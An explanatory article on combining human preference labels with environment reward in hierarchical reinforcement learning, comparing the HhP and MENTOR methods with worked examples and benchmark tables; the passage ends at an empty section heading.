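# Combining human preferences with environment reward in hierarchical reinforcement learning

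## Two levels of control and two sources of reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into levels, with one setting intermediate targets and another choosing the movements to reach them. Such an agent can also learn from people, who compare pieces of its behaviour and say which is better. A designer with both the task's own reward and people's comparisons must decide how much each should shape the training, and researchers disagree on this. Nearly all their evidence comes from simulated robots, grid worlds and video games.

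### The task and its reward

As an example, an agent in a small grid world starts in a room with a locked door. A key lies in one corner, and the goal is on the far side of the door. The agent must fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal. The environment gives a reward of +1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every step before that.

At each time step the agent is in some state, which here means its position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. It picks an action, such as a step to the left or "use key", and the environment produces a reward and a new state. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the hierarchical field, define it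 in the standard way:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1, so a shorter route to the same positive reward has a higher return. If the environment gives +1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.99, the return at the start is about 0.14 for an agent that reaches the goal on its 200th step and 0.37 for one that reaches it on its 100th.

Environment reward in this task is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. An agent that moves at random learns nothing until it happens to find the key, open the door, and reach the goal, in that order, within one episode (one attempt from start to finish). Suppose random movement finds the key in one episode out of ten, goes on to open the door in a tenth of those, and then reaches the goal in a tenth of what remains. The agent then needs a thousand episodes on average to get its first +1. Even then, the reward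 does not show which of the 200 actions led to it, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem. For example, if the agent picked up the key and also took a detour along the wall, the reward does not show that only the key mattered.

### Who decides what, and for what reward

A two-level agent shortens the problem by dividing decisions between a high-level controller and a low-level policy. The controller picks a subgoal g, such as "get the key", based on the state s. The low-level policy picks each action a based on the state and the subgoal. In the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the controller is π_H(g | s) and the low-level policy is π_L(a | s, g). For example, in Bougie and Ichise's *Hierarchical learning from human preferences and curiosity* (2021), the low level carries out the subgoal "reach the door" as "go left", "jump", "go down", "use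 key". Papers also call the controller a meta-controller, manager or high-level policy. Three well-chosen subgoals solve the key-and-door task, so the controller has three decisions to get right, while a single-level agent has 200.

The key and the doorway are natural subgoals because they are what Klissarov and colleagues call bottlenecks, small sets of states that the agent must pass through to get anywhere new. However, dividing the task badly can slow learning, and finding a good division can take more experience than solving the task directly.

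Designs differ on when a subgoal ends. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents HIRO, a system for simulated robots in which the controller chooses a subgoal every c steps, whether or not the agent has reached the previous one. With c = 10, a 200-step episode contains 20 high-level decisions, and the controller may have to pick the key several times in a row. In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017), a subgoal lasts until the agent reaches it or uses up a fixed number of attempts, H.

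In the ordinary design, the two levels also learn from different rewards. The controller receives the environment reward, which HIRO sums over the c steps. The low-level policy receives an internal reward for following the controller's subgoals. HIRO sets this to minus the distance between the agent and its subgoal, so an agent four squares from the key gets −4 and an agent one square away gets −1. The low-level policy can therefore start learning long before the agent first receives a +1 from the environment. Bougie and Ichise describe a simpler version, in which the low-level policy receives a positive reward only when it achieves the subgoal.

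Klissarov and colleagues report that early work on managers and workers withheld the environment reward from the low-level policy, that later systems gave it either both rewards or the environment reward alone, and that nobody has yet compared these options thoroughly. How to mix two rewards is therefore an open question even without human feedback.

The hierarchy also does not solve the problem of sparse reward at the top level. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, point out that the low level gets dense feedback and many trials, while the controller gets sparse, delayed reward and roughly a tenth as many observations. In the grid world, the controller earns 0 for "get the key", 0 for "open the door" and +1 for "go to the goal". It therefore earns no reward until it has found that sequence and the low-level policy has carried it out.

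### Moving ground and subgoals out of reach

Both levels usually learn at the same time, which causes a problem called non-stationarity, meaning that the results of the controller's choices change even though the environment does not. Early in training, the controller picks "get the key" and the low-level policy ends up at the opposite wall. A hundred thousand steps later, the same subgoal from the same square gets the agent the key. This most affects agents that learn from stored experience, because their memory is full of records of where a subgoal led from a given state and how much reward it earned, and the old records are no longer accurate. Levy and colleagues add that a low-level policy also makes random moves to explore, which changes the results further. Srivastava and Jerath note that the low-level policy has a matching problem, since the subgoals it must learn to reach keep changing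 as the controller learns.

Two early fixes are still the usual points of comparison. HIRO, by Nachum and colleagues, relabels past experience with whichever of ten candidate subgoals makes the recorded actions most probable under the current low-level policy, so a failed trip to the key may be stored as a trip to the wall. Levy and colleagues replace the original subgoal with the place the agent actually reached, as though the controller had chosen that place and a perfect low-level policy had reached it. They then give the controller a reward of −1 for every decision that does not reach the final goal and 0 for one that does.

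Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, describe a limitation of each repair. Substituting the end point works only if the controller's reward does not depend on the route. Two low-level policies could reach the same spot after collecting rewards of 1 and 10 on the way, and the substitution would treat them as equivalent. HIRO's rewriting handles rewards along the route, but it directly corrects only the estimate for the substitute subgoal, not for the one the controller chose. Liu and Jing's method estimates the value of a specified subgoal under the current low-level policy. On Ant Fall, where a simulated four-legged robot has to use a block as a bridge, their method succeeded 32.8% of the time, against 9.6% for their implementation of HIRO, averaged over five training runs of ten million steps each.

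The controller can also set a subgoal that the low-level policy cannot reach. In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) list three reasons: limited skill, obstacles and excessive distance. While the door is locked, "go to the goal" fails because of an obstacle, and more practice at walking will not help. "Get the key" may fail only because the low-level policy is still poor, in which case the controller should keep trying it. Hwang and colleagues argue that replacing a missed subgoal with the point the agent reached makes high-level learning worse. Every failure is stored as a success at something else, so the controller keeps choosing useless subgoals, and when the agent does eventually succeed, the credit is spread over too many decisions.

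Levy and colleagues had recognized part of this danger and added occasional tests in which the low-level policy pursues the subgoal without exploratory moves. If it fails to reach the subgoal within H actions, the controller receives a penalty of −H (−5 when H = 5, compared with the usual −1). Agents trained without the tests did markedly worse, and so did agents whose controller was penalized for every miss, including misses that exploratory moves might have caused. Srivastava and Jerath go further and ask for subgoals that are predictable as well as reachable. If a robot can both squeeze through a narrow doorway and walk to a nearby hallway junction, but reaches the junction far more reliably, their method steers the controller toward the junction.

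### From preference labels to a reward model

A person looking at the grid can see at once that the key comes before the door. The simplest way to pass this on to the agent is to show the person two options and ask which is better. The answer is called a preference label. The options may be two subgoals or two short clips of behaviour. Most schemes also let the person answer that the options are equally good, and some let them answer that the two cannot be compared. Judging options is easier than demonstrating. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) survey the field in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* and report a related experiment in which people scored an agent's actions and the agent ended up better at the task than its trainers.

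One label covers one pair, however, and the controller needs a number for every subgoal it might consider. A reward model supplies it. This is a network that takes in an option and puts out a score, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the labels. The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley–Terry formula. If the two options have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

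Suppose the model gives "get the key" a score of 1.2 and "walk to the far wall" a score of 0.2. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22, the predicted chance that a person prefers getting the key is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%.

*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula directly to subgoals. It draws pairs of past decisions from the controller's memory, where each decision consists of a state, a subgoal and the final goal. A person labels each pair with a number v, which is 0 if they prefer the first option, 1 if they prefer the second and 0.5 for a tie. Training raises (1 − v) log p₁ + v log p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the predicted chances that the person prefers the first or the second option. If the person chooses the key, the label pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.27, which is 1 minus the predicted chance of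 that choice. If the person chooses the wall, the label pushes the scores together with a force of 0.73. Labels that contradict the model therefore change it most, which helps when the model is wrong but does harm when the person has made a mistake.

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%. A reward model therefore has no natural zero. One point of its score also has no fixed equivalent in environment reward, so anyone who adds the two together has to choose a weight. Because Zhou and colleagues define their scores to lie between 0 and 1, the difference can never exceed 1, and the most confident prediction their model can make is 73%.

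### Why anyone would use both

Environment reward defines success. The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal, whatever people think about keys. But this reward is almost useless in the first thousand episodes, when the controller most needs direction. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to have people who know something about the environment guide the agent's exploration while rewards are sparse or when it is stuck in mediocre behaviour. This need not take much feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite work on preferences between clips in which the feedback amounted to as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

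People also make mistakes, and some are hard to spot because the judgement behind them is sensible. Zhou and colleagues expect that people may favour subgoals close to the final goal. Someone comparing "go to the goal" with "get the key" might well pick the goal, since that is where the agent should end up. But an agent behind a locked door cannot get there without the key, and a controller trained on that label will keep issuing a subgoal that the low-level policy cannot reach. A person who judges only the destination may also not know what the low-level policy can currently do. Environment reward would eventually expose the error, but only if the agent got far enough to collect some.

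In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote that effective ways of combining human and environment reward had yet to be explored. Researchers have since taken four main positions. Some add the reward model's score to environment reward as a bonus, which directs the controller towards the key early on and which experience can override if the advice is bad. Zhou and colleagues use the reward model as the controller's only reward and train the low-level policy on whether it reaches its subgoals. *PIPER* (2024) uses sparse environment reward instead of a human judge to determine which of two attempts is better. Others hold that environment reward omits part of what people want, so they make human preference part of the objective itself. Metz and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to learn where its owners like their things put away.

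## The view that human preference should be a bonus the environment can overrule

When the reward model's score is only a bonus added to the environment reward, the agent's experience can override bad advice. Bougie and Ichise give the fullest statement of this view in an article published online in *Applied Intelligence* in September 2021. They call their method HhP, for hierarchical human preferences.

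The idea had forerunners. Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues brought preferences into hierarchical learning in *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, to reduce both robot trials and human effort. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues described preferences over the outcomes of high-level choices as a natural extension of methods in which people name the right choice. Bougie and Ichise applied preferences to tasks with sparse reward and trained the controller on both environment reward and preference labels.

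### From a label to the controller's reward

In HhP, each subgoal lasts until the low-level policy succeeds or fails. The human work begins when the episode ends.

An annotator sees an image of a state and images of two possible subgoals. In the key-and-door task, the state might show the agent at its starting square, and the subgoals might show it next to the key and next to the far wall. The annotator picks the better subgoal, calls it a tie or says the two cannot be compared. Annotators had five seconds to answer and took 1.6 seconds on average. HhP discards the pairs they could not compare. Ties have no effect either, because the published training formula has terms only for cases where one subgoal is preferred.

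The reward model takes in the state and one subgoal and puts out a score between 0 and 1. Training fits the scores to the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula. The controller's reward for choosing subgoal g in state s is then

r = β · Rᵉ + (1 − β) · b / σ.

Here Rᵉ is the environment return from choosing g and letting the low-level policy pursue it, and b is the reward model's score for g. The divisor σ is a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of these scores. Bougie and Ichise divide by it because the reward model changes as new labels arrive, and the controller learns faster when the bonus stays on a steady scale. They set β to 0.7.

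Suppose σ is 2, and the reward model gives "get the key" a score of 0.8 and "walk to the far wall" a score of 0.2. Until the agent first reaches the goal, both subgoals have an environment return of 0. The controller then receives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the key and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for the wall, so it can learn to favor the key long before it receives its first +1. A subgoal that leads to a return of 1 adds another 0.7, which is far more than the 0.09 difference between the two bonuses.

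### Why the controller does not simply obey

Bougie and Ichise give two reasons for adding a bonus for the subgoal people prefer instead of always choosing it. People make mistakes, which the agent can correct through its own experience. People also do not know every good option, and the agent may find one they never considered.

The locked door illustrates the first reason. If a person wrongly prefers "go to the goal" to "get the key", an obedient controller keeps following that advice. Under HhP, the controller gets a small bonus for each attempt at the goal but no environment reward. If it ever tries the key first and reaches the goal, the return strongly reinforces getting the key first. The second reason applies when an annotator doesn't know about a shortcut through another room, because a controller that finds the shortcut still receives the environment's reward, whatever the bonus.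 Both arguments assume that the agent sometimes reaches a reward.

The additive form is still in use. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a predicted human reward, multiplied by a weight λ, to the environment reward at every step. Unlike HhP, it treats a person's preference for safety over performance as something the agent should respect, not as a possible error.

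### Curiosity at the lower level

People give no feedback on individual movements. Each subgoal has its own low-level policy, which receives +1 for reaching the subgoal, −1 if the attempt fails and 0 at every other step. This reward is also sparse when a subgoal is far away, so HhP adds a curiosity bonus with a weight of 0.5.

The bonus comes from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network predicts badly for observations unlike those it has trained on, and the size of its error is the agent's reward for visiting somewhere new. The bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar. All the low-level policies in HhP share one pair of networks, so a policy gets little bonus for exploring an area that another policy has already covered.

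HhP also uses curiosity to find its subgoals. Bougie and Ichise noticed that curiosity tends to spike at meaningful events, such as picking up an object or getting past an obstacle. The system therefore keeps four older copies of the prediction network, saving a new one every 15,000 steps, and compares their errors with the current error. A large drop means a state used to be novel and the agent has since returned to it often. The 5% of states with the largest drops become candidates, and HhP adds a candidate to its list if its image differs enough from the subgoals already there.

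Bougie and Ichise checked the result in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores an underground labyrinth full of traps. The automatic subgoals were more numerous than a set that an expert had marked by hand, but closely resembled it and included picking up the key. Replacing the curiosity method's subgoals with random ones lowered the agent's average score on this game from 19,914 to 12,698. On a task where a simulated robot arm lifts a box to a target, random subgoals cut the success rate from 97% to 39%.

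### Choosing what to ask

Human time is limited, so HhP requests human feedback on a subgoal only when the reward model's score for it is uncertain. To measure this uncertainty, HhP scores the same state and subgoal 500 times using dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units each time. If the scores barely change, the existing labels probably cover the case. If their variance exceeds a threshold, a person compares the subgoal with the controller's second most likely choice in that state. The controller has usually ruled out the poor options by then, so one comparison can replace many. The requests stop when the label budget runs out.

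The published variance thresholds, 0.26 for the grid worlds and 0.42 for the robot tasks and Atari games, are puzzling because scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. Bougie and Ichise may have measured the variance after dividing the scores by σ, but they do not say so, and anyone rebuilding the system would have to determine whether they did.

A common alternative is to train several reward models and ask people about the cases where their predictions differ. Bougie and Ichise found this less accurate when labels were few. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had also dropped it, because it did no better than choosing questions at random and slowed training. Bougie and Ichise do not report comparing their own rule with random questions, so it is unclear how many labels the rule saves.

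### The experiments

Three annotators, recruited from friends and colleagues, supplied the human labels. They had no special expertise, but each tried a task for an hour before judging it. The experiments cover three kinds of simulated environment, and the results are averages over 10 training runs.

The first set of tasks comes from Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds that includes the key-and-door task. The layout changes each episode. In harder versions, the agent must pass through a series of rooms, or find keys hidden in boxes and move balls that block the doors. Bougie and Ichise tried budgets of 50 to 200 labels and report near-optimal policies on all four tasks. On two of them, including key-and-door, the agent progressed more slowly with 50 labels than with 150 or 200 but reached a similar final result.

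In the Fetch tasks, a simulated robot arm reaches for a target, pushes a box, lifts a box or slides a puck. The agent could use up to 750 labels, but it used an average of 156 on the lifting task. HhP's final performance matched or exceeded that of methods that learn from human demonstrations, and on the lifting task HhP reached a similar final performance with less training.

The six Atari games are the hardest test. HhP could use up to 3,000 labels and trained for 100 million steps. The table compares it with a version of HhP that uses synthetic labels and with two other methods. The first is PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, combined with the curiosity bonus described above. The second is DQfD, which learns from both the game score and an expert's recorded play.

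| Game | HhP, human labels | HhP, synthetic labels | PPO with curiosity | DQfD | Average human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 19,914 | 13,125 | 8,152 | 4,739 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 68,874 | 46,601 | 8,666 | 40,908 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,100 | 2,947 | 3,906 | 1,693 | 3,351 |
| Pitfall | 1,288 | 611 | −3 | 57 | 6,464 |
| Seaquest | 17,143 | 14,286 | 3,179 | 12,361 | 20,182 |
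| Solaris | 3,996 | 3,804 | 3,282 | 2,616 | 12,327 |

HhP has the highest machine score in the table on every game except *Gravitar*, where PPO with curiosity scores about 800 points higher. On *Pitfall*, where the other methods score almost nothing, HhP reaches only a fifth of the average human score. It beats the average human only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, although it comes within about 1% on *Private Eye*.

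These comparisons are across papers with different training conditions. Five of the six scores for PPO with curiosity match those in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, where most runs lasted 1.97 billion frames. HhP trained for 100 million steps, or about 400 million frames if each step covers four frames, as is usual for Atari, so it probably reached its scores with much less experience. However, the games in the earlier runs repeated the agent's previous action at random, which prevents an agent from succeeding by memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. Bougie and Ichise do not mention doing this. Plain PPO scored 3,426 on *Gravitar* in the earlier paper, which is higher than HhP's score, but Bougie and Ichise list it at 1,826.

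An exploration method called Go-Explore scored higher than 19,914 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a best score of 43,791 in an archived list of results, Papers With Code 2's *RND*.

Bougie and Ichise also compare HhP with the system of Ibarz and colleagues, in which people judge short clips of play. That system scored 2,829 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, even with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 labels. But Ibarz and colleagues hid the game's score from their agent to test whether human feedback could replace it, while HhP had both the score and the labels. The gap therefore cannot show that comparing subgoals works better than comparing clips.

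### How much human effort it saves

Bougie's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Improved Cognitive Capabilities* (2021), presents an earlier version of HhP. Bougie calculates that the method needs about one-sixth as much feedback as DQfD on *Montezuma's Revenge* and about one-eleventh as much on *Pitfall*, counting each action in a demonstration as one piece of feedback. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQfD used 17,949 demonstrated actions and HhP used 3,000 comparisons.

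The result is less favourable to HhP when measured in time. Ibarz and colleagues put 25 steps of Atari play at about 1.7 seconds, so an expert could produce 17,949 actions in roughly 20 minutes at normal speed, while 3,000 comparisons at 1.6 seconds each take 80 minutes. HhP's advantage is that its annotators don't have to play the game well, which matters for a task such as controlling a robot arm.

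Agents with larger label budgets generally scored higher on the Atari games, but the difference between 3,000 and 6,000 labels could be negligible. Bougie and Ichise suggest that 3,000 labels already cover the important subgoals.

The number of annotators made little difference either. On *Montezuma's Revenge* the mean score was 20,005 with one annotator, 19,321 with two and 19,914 with three. However, when there were several annotators, each run was randomly assigned to one of them, so no reward model had to learn from people who disagreed. The experiment shows only that the result did not depend on one particular person.

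### What the human labels contribute

HhP differs from PPO in that it has two levels, finds its own subgoals, explores using curiosity and learns from human preferences. To separate the effects of these differences, Bougie and Ichise trained one version without preferences and another without curiosity on all six Atari games.

The version without preferences learned faster at first. It had reached about 260 points on *Pitfall* by halfway through training but fell behind as choosing the next subgoal became harder. The version with preferences but no curiosity did much better than the one without preferences, but it needed more experience than the full system to reach similar scores. Curiosity therefore mainly sped up the low-level policies, while preferences helped the controller put subgoals in a useful order.

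Bougie and Ichise describe the version without preferences as trained "solely" on its own curiosity, but they do not say whether they also removed the environment reward from its controller. If they did, the comparison overstates the value of the human labels, because two things changed at once.

The synthetic labels, which came from a network instead of human annotators, give another estimate. The network learned from the agent's own experience to predict the average return from pursuing a given subgoal in a given state, and it labeled the subgoal with the higher prediction as preferred. Such labels contain no knowledge from outside the environment. On *Montezuma's Revenge* they led to a mean score of 13,125, compared with 19,914 with human labels and 8,152 for PPO with curiosity. About two-fifths of HhP's lead over PPO with curiosity on that game therefore remains without human labels.

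Bougie and Ichise describe human and synthetic labels as performing similarly in most games, but say human labels did clearly better on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*. They attribute this advantage to the length of these games, since a network can hardly estimate returns that arrive so late. Their figures also show a large gap on *Private Eye*, where synthetic labels lowered the score by about a third, as they did on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The gap was about 5% on *Gravitar* and *Solaris*. Human knowledge thus seems most useful where environment reward is hardest to learn from, as supporters of a bonus would expect.

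Ibarz and colleagues found the opposite on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where their agent did clearly worse with human labels than with synthetic ones. The synthetic labels were based on much better information, because they came from comparing clips by the true game score, with no need to estimate future returns. The annotators also marked down clips in which the player died, although the game does not deduct points for this, and results on this game were very sensitive to labelling errors. In several games, annotators who tried to reward promising exploration trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour. The agent never saw the game's score, so it had no signal that the advice was bad. This fits the argument for letting the environment overrule people, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the matter.

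People may not have to provide all the labels if a machine can provide useful ones. Bougie and Ichise propose asking another trained agent for advice, or mixing its labels with human ones. Klissarov and colleagues describe a later system, Motif, that takes its labels from a large language model. The language model compares pairs of observations from the game *NetHack*, and Motif turns the resulting preferences into a reward using the same Bradley–Terry formula. Unlike the network in HhP, a language model has general knowledge that the agent could not have gained from its own attempts.

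### Where the method is limited

HhP must detect when the agent has reached a subgoal, since the low-level reward depends on it. In Minigrid it compares the current state with the subgoal, and in the Fetch tasks it checks whether the distance to the target is at most 0.05. Atari games offer no such measure, so HhP counts a subgoal as complete when at least 20% of the pixels inside a box on the screen change. A designer would need to find an equivalent test for each new task, though Bougie and Ichise suggest that the agent might eventually learn one itself.

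The annotators are also limited to comparing subgoals the system has already found. If the agent has never discovered that it needs the key, a person cannot suggest it. At best, they can say that the two subgoals offered are equally good or cannot be compared. Bougie and Ichise would like a future version to recognize when its list lacks a good option and ask a person to supply one.

The weight β deserves more study than it has received. Bougie and Ichise list the values they tried for several settings, including the learning rate, network size and query threshold, but they give no such list for β and report results only for 0.7. The thesis also uses 0.7 without comparing it to other values. Bougie and Ichise did not run HhP with β = 0 either, which would have left the controller with human preferences alone and shown what it loses by following them. They did test HhP with deliberately wrong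 labels, and its scores held up fairly well, but without a β = 0 controller tested on the same labels, we can't tell how much of that resilience comes from the environment reward.

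## The view that human preference should guide subgoals and the environment should train actions

Zhou and colleagues' method, MENTOR, keeps the two signals separate. People's preferences determine which subgoals the controller learns to choose, and the results of the agent's own movements determine which actions the low-level policy learns to take. The controller's reward contains no environment reward, so the controller is close to the β = 0 version that Bougie and Ichise left untested. Zhou and colleagues released the method in 2024 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Emerging Topics in Computational Intelligence* in 2025.

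### Separate rewards for the two levels

The argument for separation is that people are good at giving directions even for tasks they cannot do themselves. Someone who could not steer a robot arm can still see that the block should go around the obstacle. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton start from a similar concern about AI models in general, that people take a long time to read very large outputs and struggle to judge them reliably. They therefore study hierarchy as a way to use human feedback more efficiently. Zhou and colleagues also expect hierarchy to reduce the effect of vague or noisy preferences.

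In MENTOR, the controller chooses a subgoal based on the current state and the final goal. The subgoal can be any state, including the final goal. The low-level policy then acts until it reaches the subgoal or the episode ends. After each episode, the reward model trains on new preference labels, and MENTOR uses the updated model to recompute the rewards in the controller's memory so that the controller does not keep learning from outdated rewards.

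Annotators compare only subgoal choices from the last few episodes, because the controller would learn little from labels on subgoals that the low-level policy mastered long ago. When Zhou and colleagues removed this restriction, the reward model had to learn scores for the whole state space, which was harder and took more computation.

The low-level policy receives 1 when the agent comes within a small distance of its subgoal and 0 otherwise, which is not strictly environment reward. The simulated robot tasks have their own reward, −1 at each step until the object is within 5 cm of its target and 0 once it is there, but neither level of MENTOR trains on it. The task affects training through the final goal, which the controller receives as an input and the annotator uses as a reference point. MENTOR therefore suits tasks where success means reaching a state that the designer can specify in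 advance. A game such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where success is a high score, has no such state.

MENTOR trains two low-level policies. One explores, and its reward includes the same kind of curiosity bonus as in HhP. The base policy learns from the explorer's experience but receives only the subgoal reward. With a single policy, the curiosity bonus can pull the agent away from its subgoal towards places that are merely new. Both policies also learn from failed attempts by treating the place the agent reached as the subgoal.

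Some methods that separate rewards by level also use human input at the lower level. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) turns human specifications into rewards for both levels, so the lower reward can depend on each action as well as on the current subtask. This matters when people care about how the agent does something. For example, an owner may want a robot to fetch a key without knocking over a vase, but cannot express that by choosing between "get the key" and "open the door".

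### Good directions, but too far ahead

Zhou and colleagues designed much of MENTOR around people's tendency to favor subgoals that are close to the final goal but still out of the agent's reach.

Their Four Rooms task shows the trouble this can cause. The agent starts in the lower-right room and the goal is in the upper-right room, but the route between them runs through the two rooms on the left. An annotator who picks whichever subgoal is closer to the goal in a straight line will send the agent into a wall.

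The low-level policy learns little from such a subgoal, since it receives 0 on every attempt. Penalizing the controller for missed subgoals, as Levy and colleagues proposed, does not help much either. If the low-level policy misses every subgoal, every choice gets the same penalty, so the controller cannot learn which choices are better.

Zhou and colleagues observed the problem when they trained MENTOR on Four Rooms without a limit on distance. The controller followed the preference labels and soon moved its subgoals to the goal's corner, although the low-level policy could not yet reach it. With a limit, the subgoals moved during training from the lower-right room to the lower-left room, then the upper-left room, and finally the goal.

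### Keeping subgoals within reach

The limit consists of a model that estimates how far away a subgoal is, a maximum distance k, and a penalty for exceeding k.

The distance model is a network that predicts how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. It trains on recent attempts. If the agent was in one state at step 10 and another at step 25, the model learns that they are 15 steps apart. If the agent never reached its subgoal, the model learns to place that subgoal at a distance of L, the length of the whole attempt. Without this second rule, the model would learn only about places the agent had reached, and could badly underestimate the distance to the others. Zhou and colleagues found such errors when they removed the rule.

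The maximum distance k changes with the agent's ability. MENTOR regularly tests the base policy on subgoals from the controller. If the policy reaches at least 60% of them, k increases by a fixed amount, and if it reaches fewer than 30%, k decreases by the same amount. Otherwise, k stays the same.

The controller then maximizes

score − α · max(d − k, 0),

where the score comes from the reward model, d is the estimated distance to the subgoal and α (alpha) is the weight on the penalty. A subgoal within the limit has no penalty.

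The published formula defines d as the distance between the subgoal and the final goal, which would push the controller towards the most ambitious subgoals. But Zhou and colleagues describe the limit as applying to the subgoal's distance from the agent's current state, and they train the distance model that way, so they almost certainly meant d to be that distance.

Suppose that in the key-and-door task the reward model gives "go to the goal" a score of 0.9 and "get the key" a score of 0.6. The key is 12 steps away. The agent has never reached the goal in attempts of 100 steps, so the goal's estimated distance is 100. If k is 15, the goal exceeds the limit by 85 steps and the key is within it. With α = 0.001, the goal's adjusted score is 0.9 − 0.085 = 0.815, and the controller still chooses it. With α = 0.01, the adjusted score is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05, and the controller chooses the key. The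 controller's choice switches at an α of about 0.0035.

A designer could hardly know this number in advance, and it changes as k and the scores change. MENTOR therefore adjusts α during training:

α ← α + η · (average d − k),

where η (eta) is a small learning rate and α cannot fall below 0. If the controller's subgoals are on average too far away, α rises until closer ones become more attractive. If they are comfortably within the limit, α falls and the preference scores matter more. The update uses d − k, which can be negative, because the penalty term itself is never below 0 and would only ever push α up.

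Zhou and colleagues compared this rule with fixed values of α on FetchPickAndPlace, where a simulated arm must move a block to a target that may be in mid-air. With α at 0.5 or 5, the controller was slow to bring its subgoals within the limit. With α at 20, the agent learned faster, but training was unstable and depended heavily on how much k changed at a time. With the automatic rule, the agent learned fast without tuning that amount.

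**α balances human guidance against reachability, not environment reward, so it is not a counterpart of β in HhP.** MENTOR's controller can learn from the environment that a subgoal is too far away, but not that it is useless. If people wrongly give "walk to the far wall" a high score and the wall is ten steps away, the penalty is zero and nothing discourages the controller from choosing that subgoal again. In HhP, a return of +1 from a different choice could eventually outweigh the mistake.

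While the limit k is small, the controller settles on the best subgoal within range. Increasing k makes better subgoals available, but the controller does not propose them, so no one compares them and the reward model never learns their value. Zhou and colleagues therefore give the controller a small bonus for varying its choices. They also tried a curiosity bonus at this level, but it worked less well. By the time a once-distant subgoal becomes a good choice, it may already count as familiar.

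Other researchers make the controller consider reachability without using human feedback. *MATCH* (2026) describes a system that follows language instructions through simulated environments. Its planner earns reward for covering the described route in the right order and loses reward when the lower level misses a target the planner set. This penalty depends on an actual miss, whereas MENTOR's depends on a predicted distance. Hwang and colleagues record each missed subgoal as a failure, along with the last waypoint the agent reached, and train the controller on these records.

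The choice of progress measure also matters. *MATCH* reports that its planner's success rate fell by 1.5 percentage points when it was rewarded for the general similarity between two paths instead of for ordered progress. Rewarding ordered progress requires a known route, however. When there isn't one, preference labels can provide a sense of direction.

### How much the labels help

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of labels in each round and the time between rounds, then counted how many 100-step episodes MENTOR needed to reach 100% success. They do not say which task they used. The table gives the average and spread over five training runs.

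| Labels per round | Round every 25 episodes | Round every 50 episodes | Round every 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,565 ± 128 | 1,765 ± 268 | 1,820 ± 261 |
| 25 | 1,455 ± 165 | 1,770 ± 108 | 1,683 ± 203 |
| 50 | 1,406 ± 55 | 1,735 ± 253 | 1,760 ± 277 |

Without labels, the agent needed 3,522 ± 1,441 episodes. Ten labels every 100 episodes, or about 180 in total, cut this by nearly half, to 1,820 ± 261. The highest rate, 50 labels every 25 episodes, cut it to 1,406 ± 55. That took about 2,800 labels, roughly fifteen times as many, to save another 414 episodes. The labels also made training more predictable, with a much smaller spread in the number of episodes.

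Zhou and colleagues conclude that more labels and more frequent labels both help, but their figures support the second claim better. When labels were collected every 50 episodes, going from 10 to 50 per round made almost no difference. The agent learned faster with 10 labels every 25 episodes than with 50 every 100, even though it received fewer in total (about 630 against 880). This fits the idea that labels are most useful when they concern what the agent can do now, but with only five runs per setting, the difference could be due to chance.

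The baseline also limits what we can conclude from the table. Zhou and colleagues do not say what the controller learned from when it had no labels, and nothing suggests that they gave it the environment reward instead. The comparison shows that the controller learns faster with preference labels than without them, but not that preference labels are a better reward for it than environment reward or the two combined.

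A script produced nearly all the labels. In the robot tasks, it picked whichever option was closer to the target in a straight line, so the labels had the same bias towards distant subgoals that Zhou and colleagues expect from people. These tasks are therefore a reasonable test of the distance limit. In Four Rooms, the script scored positions by their distance to the next doorway, or to the goal in the last room, and subtracted more in rooms further from the end. These labels reflect the route to the goal, so they contain far more information than a reward for reaching it. Zhou and colleagues used human labels in only one training run, on Four Rooms, where the agent learned about as fast as with the script.

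### Comparisons and missing parts

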